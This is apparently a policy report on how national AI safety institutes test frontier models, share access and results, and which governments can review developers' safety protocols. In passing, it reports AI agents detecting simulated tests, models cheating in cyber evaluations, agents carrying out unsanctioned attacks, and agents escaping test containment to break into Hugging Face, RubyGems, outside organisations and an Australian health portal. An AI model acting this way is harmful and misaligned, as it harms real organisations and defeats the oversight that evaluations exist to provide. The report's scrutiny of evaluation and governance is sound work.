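To test an agent in another language, the institutes had to translate parts of its tools as well as its tasks. If a name appears in one script in the task and another in the tool, the tool may not find it. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it had put the names into English. Translators also adapted the content. In the Hindi version, Singapore replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money. This is more realistic for Indian users but changes the test slightly.

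Language can also make a model look safer than it is. The smaller model did about eight points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving private information. The Canadian reviewers thought this was because the model was worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi, and they expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

A prompting technique that suits one model and task may not suit another. In the pilot, the US asked for step-by-step reasoning on SQuAD2.0 and got the highest score. In the later InterCode hacking tests, however, Model E solved 67.5% of the tasks with the ordinary prompt and 62% to 63% with two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. This difference may be partly chance, as the institutes found no significant effect from prompts when they analysed all the settings together.

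**Sampling settings.** A language model builds its answer piece by piece, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. When the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on InterCode, but its average score fell by about two-fifths. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out the least likely choices. In a separate test, South Korea found that temperature did not significantly affect how safely the larger model from the fraud tests behaved.

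In the hacking tests, the detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F hardly changed. The key findings in the full report and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which summarises that report, both swap the two models.

When the institutes removed either of the agents' two main programming tools, scores fell only slightly, because the agents usually found a way to run the same commands through the other tool. Scores also barely rose when the institutes doubled the amount of text the agents could process in each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words). A more capable model might have made better use of the extra tokens.

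Faults in the environment may have mattered more. One InterCode task required a file from the internet, which the agents' isolated computer could not reach, and both models failed it ten times out of ten. Another task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the faults only partly explain the failures, but the models' scores may be too low.

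Agents may also behave differently in a test than with a real customer if they detect that the environment is simulated. In the English fraud and privacy tasks, agents appeared to detect the simulation at least seven times. One generated false personal data and then advised the user to use such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

Two institutes could have identical logs and still publish very different scores if they count repeated attempts differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of its attempts. If the tester reports the average, the model scores 30% on that task. If the tester counts the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, as both institutes did in the US–UK hacking tests, the chance of getting credit is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Mixed results are common in real tests, and on the 79 InterCode tasks, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others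 on 39, while Model F did so on 45.

Two language models and human graders assessed the agents in the fraud and privacy tests. One model disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases on average, and the other in about 28%. The automatic graders were usually more lenient than people, but were stricter in Mandarin. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, but some automatic graders passed it.

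People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. With 156 tasks in each language, deciding three such cases differently can change a pass rate by about two percentage points. The appendices by France and Canada give different English pass rates for the same model, 60% and 57%, without explaining the difference.

An agent passed if it refused a harmful request but failed if it refused an innocent one. When the user's request was merely vague or risky, an agent also failed if it could not work the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. France recommended looking at each type of task separately, which would give a regulator much more information.

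### What the members agreed in 2026

The members discussed good practice in San Diego, and in February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for before starting.
2. Explain the methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the test to its purpose, whether that is to find the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use.
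4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Report each evaluation separately, including how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. State the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
8. Consider other languages and cultures.

Points 2 and 5 would help a foreign authority most, because it would then know how evaluators reached a score. But the members wrote that evaluations should be repeatable "in principle", and they did not specify how much evaluators should disclose. Publishing the details of a test is riskier when the ability it measures is more dangerous, but a foreign government will also want to check those details more.

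The members also left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what evaluators with limited resources should do first, how much flexibility report templates should allow, and how to test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them.

In July 2026, Network members met again in Seoul and released their first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and based it partly on draft guidance from NIST. So although the US stayed out of the third exercise, its approach has considerably influenced the members' recommendations.

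The document addresses several problems from the joint exercises. It says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but need not always use the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. By this standard, the three SQuAD2.0 scores were all legitimate, but they would mislead anyone who did not know how each institute had tested the models.

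Evaluators should also divide the questions into three groups. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, perhaps 70–80% of the total to improve their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Without this split, they might fit the prompts to particular questions and overestimate the model's general ability. The members call these percentages a rule of thumb, which would not suit every test. With 40 questions, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score, and a single answer could shift it by 8 to 12 percentage points.

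The members advise evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and the automatic grader's decisions, and to check a sample of those decisions against human judgement. They also advise recording the model's version, the settings, the code and the company that ran the model for them, because the same model can perform differently on different companies' systems. Another institute with access to these records could look for mistakes without repeating the whole test.

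The document also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This might have alerted Singapore to its low arithmetic score sooner. But testers who look hardest for faults in their own tests when they disagree with the developer tend to end up agreeing with it, which is a drawback if their job is to check the developer's claims.

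The network's members have produced non-binding guidance, and formal standards bodies work separately. The members have not yet published an exercise in which two institutes follow the guidance independently and compare their scores.

### What the best practice document leaves out

The document covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of what a model knows or can do. The members excluded the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents, assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something. They refer readers to other guides for some of these topics and note that much of their advice also applies to agents. Their next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions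 in AI measurement* (2026).

Anyone reviewing a safety protocol would need most of what is missing. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber-attacks, for instance, depends on what a model can do without human help. Questions about hacking can test the model's knowledge, but to find out whether it can complete an attack, the tester has to run it as an agent with tools and a target. Every setting that the third exercise examined then becomes relevant.

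The main concern with biological weapons is whether a model would let someone do what they otherwise could not. An uplift study can test this, but the result depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. Until the institutes agree on these conditions, one country's study could suggest that a model is dangerous while another's suggests that it adds little.

A reviewer would also have to try to break the safeguards that a release above the High threshold depends on. The British and American institutes scored such attempts differently in 2024, and the Network's document contains no common scale.

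Even if the members agreed on every test, they could still interpret the results differently. Suppose two institutes find that a model solves 45% of a set of hacking challenges. One might decide this is safely below a protocol's threshold because real targets are better defended. The other might decide the model has reached the threshold because criminals would have more time and better tools than the testers did. The Network's advice would help them agree on the 45% figure, but a protocol has to state what the company will do in response to that result.

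A paper from France's institute on using limited resources recommends, according to UK AISI's summary, that evaluators first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The members would find it harder to agree on the decisions themselves, because the EU's AI Office can enforce a law while UK AISI and CAISI can only advise.

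## Who decides whether a foreign institute may test a model before release?

The developer decides, but in 2026 the US government showed how strongly it can influence the decision. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their new models back from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and in October it reportedly reversed its position.

### What a foreign reviewer needs

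A foreign reviewer needs access to the model, preferably a version with weakened safeguards, because refusals can hide dangerous capabilities. To tell whether the developer followed its own rules, the reviewer also needs confidential documents, such as the developer's test results and its records of decisions made under its safety protocol. And it needs time with the developer's staff, who can explain strange results or fix a faulty connection before access ends.

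UK AISI gets all its access to models by agreement with developers. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". The institute also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. The government rarely discloses which models the institute has. When an MP asked in January 2026 about the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

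Until the summer of 2026, goodwill gave UK AISI good access to new models. In April, it was the only government body outside the US with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also had access to Fable, a related model for general use, before its release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

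### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI also depends on agreements, but it deals with companies in its own country and can bring in the rest of the US government. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). This brings the total to five developers.

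NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the arrangements. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts, gives regular feedback.

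The agreements also support testing in classified environments, although CAISI's task is to lead the unclassified work. Classified testing lets officials use secret knowledge of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks, but it may prevent a foreign institute from seeing the test, the result or even the reason for a decision. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, observes that governments do not want to depend on either classified American assessments or the companies' own claims.

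### The June restriction on foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

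Officials were worried about a jailbreak that could let people use Fable 5's hacking skills. Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the department gave:

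- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Neither fits easily. The military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about AI, that users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough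 of those answers. The essay expresses doubt that this possibility is enough and calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

On 26 June, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations that could now use it were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had put certain safeguards in place first. A customer with employees in Canada had sued a week before the directive ended, but ending it did not settle whether the government had the power to issue such an order.

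The restriction applied to much more than testing. But the definition of a foreign person includes organisations not incorporated in the US, so on its face the order also covered UK AISI. British testers could have had an agreement with Anthropic and still needed an American licence.

In late June, the administration also got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners with a request rather than a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo, obtained by The Information, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The administration approved a broad launch after further testing. By September, both companies had good reason to take a request from Washington seriously.

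### The dispute of September and October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper also reported that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

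Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

Anthropic did not explain publicly why it had left the institute out. In its launch post, quoted in Greek in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. This suggests that the government had some part in the decision, but it doesn't show how large that part was.

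On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to two unnamed people, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

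The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos Preview, Fable and Astra, unless American officials had reviewed each of them first. The June executive order does give the government access before other trusted partners when a developer volunteers a model. The request may have been an attempt to apply that sequence to an allied government.

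The British government did not criticise the White House or confirm the request on the record. It said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that "no country can tackle [the risks] alone". British officials played down the effect on the institute.

UK AISI could still test models it already had. On 28 September it published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It could also test models with public weights, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without the US government's help. But it had found in July that these were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an institute with only open models would be measuring dangers that the leading companies' customers had faced months before.

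The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that Britain had worked with the US "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, NDTV Profit reported. He also said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks.

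Narayan named only one new model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether the institute now had Mythos 5.1. He was "very confident" about future access, but told reporters that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the dates when the request began and ended. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report. The reversal also allows, but does not require, American developers to share their models with the British.

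UK AISI has continued to receive OpenAI's models. On 1 December, it announced that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyber-attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test, which the institute had spent five months building, in just over five hours. The simulation had no human defenders, and the testers ran the models without their usual safeguards. UK AISI plans to try models from other companies next. Its published list of work up to 26 October includes an investigation of Mythos 5, but nothing on Mythos 5.1.

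### Should the home government go first?

The American official's reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so a government that gets it early can repair its own systems before others find the flaws. But Britain needs that time too. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to patch them faster. If only the US gets access before release, its allies can't start repairs until attackers may already have the model.

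Secrecy is a better reason not to share some tests with foreign institutes. A test might reveal what American agencies know about biological weapons, or where a particular network is weak. This justifies withholding those tests and their results, but a foreign institute could still run its own tests on the same model.

The risk of theft grows with the number of organisations that hold sensitive material. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that stolen weights could help rival states catch up and that leaked test methods could help criminals draw out dangerous abilities from a model. The risk also depends on the kind of access. Testers who reach a model through the developer's servers never hold the weights, though they may still learn how to break its safeguards.

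UK AISI has also had trouble containing the models it tests. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security and says more work remains. The Americans could fairly ask for proof of better containment before sharing a more capable model. However, Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, so American testers should face the same demand.

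Some in Washington may object to foreign testing on broader grounds. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that the US increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He calls any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

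People outside the US bear much of the risk but have no say in the American review. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. An American review focused mainly on American systems might not have looked for weaknesses in an Australian one. Foreign testers can also find problems that the home institute misses. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI.

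An institute that relies on another government's permission also has reason to soften its findings. UK AISI shows little sign of having done so. It published its critical results on Astra four days after the news of the White House request. But outsiders would struggle to tell if the institute had toned down a report or chosen not to write one. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory.

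The US could lose foreign users too. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators warn that a "black-box" American process could lead foreign governments and companies to adopt Chinese models instead. Campaigners make a narrower request in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), urging President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. Allies would then at least know how long they might have to wait and what the Americans would be doing in the meantime.

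The case for letting the home government go first is strongest when the delay is short and has a fixed end. Repairs to American systems might justify a head start of a few weeks, but not keeping the model from an allied institute until after release, when it is too late for that institute to prepare its own government.

### What institutes could share when only one has the model

Suppose CAISI has access to a new model and UK AISI does not. CAISI could still share some of its work, and how much UK AISI could verify would depend on what it received.

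If UK AISI received only CAISI's conclusion, such as "this model cannot carry out a major cyber-attack alone", it would have no evidence to check. It could compare the conclusion with the developer's claims, but the two might agree because CAISI had relied on the developer's evidence.

Scores would let the British see whether the conclusion followed from the results and whether the new model had done better than older ones on the same test. They would not show how hard CAISI had tried to bring out the model's abilities. UK AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed more computing power, so a low score could be the result of a low limit.

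If UK AISI had CAISI's methods, including the code, prompts and computing limits, it could judge whether the test suited its purpose. UK AISI could also run the same procedure on a model that both institutes have and compare the scores. That would check CAISI's procedure, but not what happened when CAISI applied it to the new model.

Full transcripts reveal much more because they record what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get the same score as one that breaks into the target, but a reader of the transcript may be able to tell them apart. The reader can also look for broken tools and wrongly graded answers. But UK AISI would have to trust that CAISI had sent every transcript, and it could not ask the model anything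 new.

With access to the model, UK AISI could repeat CAISI's tests, test more intensively and look for dangers that CAISI had not considered. But if CAISI had tested a version without safeguards and UK AISI received the public version, refusals could prevent UK AISI from reproducing the results.

| What UK AISI receives | What it can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | Whether it matches the developer's public claims | The evidence and the reasoning |
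| Scores | Whether the conclusion fits the results | How CAISI ran and graded the test |
| Methods | Whether the test was suitable and works on another model | What happened with the new model |
| Full transcripts | Whether the model cheated, the tools failed or the grader made mistakes | That the record is complete, and what other tests would find |
| The model | Whether the results hold up, and what new tests find | That the public will get the same version |

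Each step also exposes more information. Thurnherr proposes asking whether the information may be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Under this proposal, if either is true, the British and American institutes should not share the information with the whole Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Evaluation standards and software such as Inspect easily pass this test. Detailed methods, and results shared after a model's release, need case-by-case decisions. Test results shared before release and access to an unreleased model are the most restricted, but a foreign government would need them to act before the model reached its public.

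As a compromise, UK AISI could write its own tests and have CAISI run them. UK AISI would receive the transcripts, and the model would stay under American control. Both institutes have used Inspect, so the practical difficulties should be manageable. However, CAISI would see the tests, and UK AISI might not want to reveal its private ones.

None of this would give UK AISI the internal documents it would need to review the company's safety protocol. If CAISI's agreement with the company kept it from sharing any copies it held, UK AISI would have to ask the company for them.

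## Which jurisdiction could approve a foreign developer's protocol?

If a developer won't share its internal documents voluntarily, a government needs a law that applies to that developer to get them. Several governments can claim authority over the same developer, and some already have relevant laws. None of the laws described below requires a developer to get its safety protocol approved before training or releasing a model.

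### Four grounds for authority

Suppose a company based in San Francisco trains a model at a data centre in Texas and sells access to customers in the EU and the UK. In a later test, one of its agents escapes and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Leeds.

California and the US federal government have the most authority over this company because it is based there. Their courts can question its managers, demand its records and order it to change how it works, including how it handles models it never sells.

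Texas has a claim to jurisdiction because the training takes place there. It could, for example, attach safety conditions to a data centre's permit. Jurisdiction based on the place of training would matter more to a country that hosts data centres for foreign developers and has no other authority over their development work. But a company can train its next model elsewhere, or spread one training run over several sites, so an authority might not keep control for long.

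The EU and the UK can claim authority over a foreign developer because it sells to people there. Most product rules work this way. A Japanese carmaker, for example, has to meet British standards for the cars it sells in Britain, wherever it builds them. The developer complies because it wants the customers, so the EU and the UK have much less influence over a model that it only uses internally.

The UK also has a claim because the harm occurred in Leeds. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI on similar grounds over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Such a claim normally arises only after someone has been harmed. It is a poor basis for approving a protocol in advance, because an escaped agent could attack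 computers almost anywhere and every government could demand a say.

A state has more freedom to pass laws about conduct abroad than to act there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but left states much freer to apply their own laws to events elsewhere. Parliament could therefore require the San Francisco company to submit its protocol, but British inspectors could not enter its offices without American consent. If the company refused, Britain could bar the model from its market or pursue any assets the company had in the UK.

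### What each government can do

| Law or commitment | Who holds the power | What they can do about a protocol | Enforcement by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Receive it, assess whether the developer meets its legal duties, require changes and fine | Binding requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | Punish a developer that does not publish or follow it | State suit against OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition |
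| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Assess developers and punish breaches | None, as it takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No public body | Nothing, though signatories promise outside assessments | None, as it is voluntary |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Receive the results of safety work, investigate and order corrections | Grace period for fines |
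| UK | No public body | UK AISI can give advice | None |

The European AI Office is the only national or regional institute in the table with legal power over developers. Elsewhere, a ministry, a state agency or a prosecutor holds that power, or no one does.

### The European Union

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The San Francisco company therefore falls under the Act as soon as it offers its model to Europeans. Before it does so, Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps copies for the authorities and answers the AI Office's questions, but does not approve anything. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the law, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why.

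Most large developers have chosen to show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework and sends any later changes within days of adopting them. It also submits a report on each of its most capable models by the time of release, but does not have to wait for a reply. The Commission judged the Code itself adequate in August 2025, so it has approved the general pattern for these frameworks but not any individual company's framework.

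Article 55 requires companies that have not signed the Code to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance for the Commission to assess. A company that refuses to sign could therefore face a more direct review of its protocol than one that signs. However, the Act does not require a favourable assessment before release.

The Commission's main powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how they escalate. The AI Office can first demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

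These powers would let the AI Office reject part of a protocol after the fact, for instance by finding a company's safeguards too weak and ordering better ones. But if the office says nothing, it has not approved the protocol, and another country would have no decision to accept.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents hacked other organisations. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations. Both developers had already supplied documents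 voluntarily, but the office reportedly found them insufficient.

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by 24 November the Commission had asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessments and safety practices. Asking about those changes comes close to reviewing the companies' protocols. The Commission was still gathering information, and campaigners were urging it to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

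### Does EU law reach a model before release?

Much of any safety protocol concerns what the developer does before release, such as how it contains a model during tests. The AI Act may not fully cover this period, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes from a closed test does not easily fit that definition.

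The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must manage severe risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. The AFP story, published by the New Indian Express as *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, also quotes four members of the European Parliament who disagree, saying that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

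Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the experts had reached no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, centered on when a company puts something on the market. On that view, the Commission has a good case for asking how a developer managed a model's risks before release if the model has since gone on sale in the EU, but a weaker one if it never goes on sale there. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased when OpenAI disclosed the incident.

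The AI Office may be able to avoid part of this problem. A developer usually has one protocol for all its advanced models, and OpenAI already sells other models in Europe, so the office can examine OpenAI's protocol even if it cannot order changes to a test of an unreleased model. According to Soares, Brussels has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

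The AI Office's capacity is also a problem. It has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, which Benifei considers far too few. According to the open letter that Uuk summarises, the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the means to check those claims. The office also needs access to the models, and an unnamed EU official admitted that delays like the one over Mythos could happen again. Although the EU can bar a model it has been unable to examine, it cannot force the US government to allow the examination.

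### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives legal force to large developers' own rules by requiring them to write, implement and publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, lists civil penalties for violations. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

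California has adopted the penalties from Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, but not the requirement that a public authority approve the rules a company writes for itself. This gives a company some reason to promise less, because a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague commitment to a precise one that the state can enforce. If an authority had to approve the framework first, it could send vague commitments back for revision.

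SB 53 defines a developer by the computing power it uses to train its models, not by where it has its offices, so the definition could include a foreign company. California would still need some connection with that company to sue it. A foreign government can read the published frameworks, but it cannot obtain the incident reports through a public records request. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California may share these reports with its own Legislature and Governor, relevant state agencies and the federal government, a list that does not include foreign institutes.

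On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI's inadequate security and monitoring created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

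AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the conduct. An order about how OpenAI tests its models would intervene more in the company's internal work than a ban on sales in Europe would. It could also protect the hospital in Leeds, though British officials would have no say in its terms.

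Home authorities can struggle to get information too. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, and his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Other states have jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI over the same attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

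New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Its assessments could give foreign authorities useful evidence about a developer's protocol. But the office cannot license a model, and it is too early to know how closely it will examine developers.

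### Washington

At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary promises, which Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI says the Accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. In November, it chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to begin this work.

The assessors may see much more than a foreign institute usually does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models among the things OpenAI may show them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

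OpenAI chose these organisations itself and agreed with them on what they would examine. Their published findings could help UK AISI or the AI Office judge whether the company follows its protocol. The findings would not be a public decision that the protocol is adequate, and the Accord gives neither the assessors nor the government the legal power to make one.

Incident reporting may become compulsory, but its legal status is unclear. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up five days earlier, said that developers must report security incidents involving their models (Reuters, via bdnews24, 2026). The group called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no account of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report.

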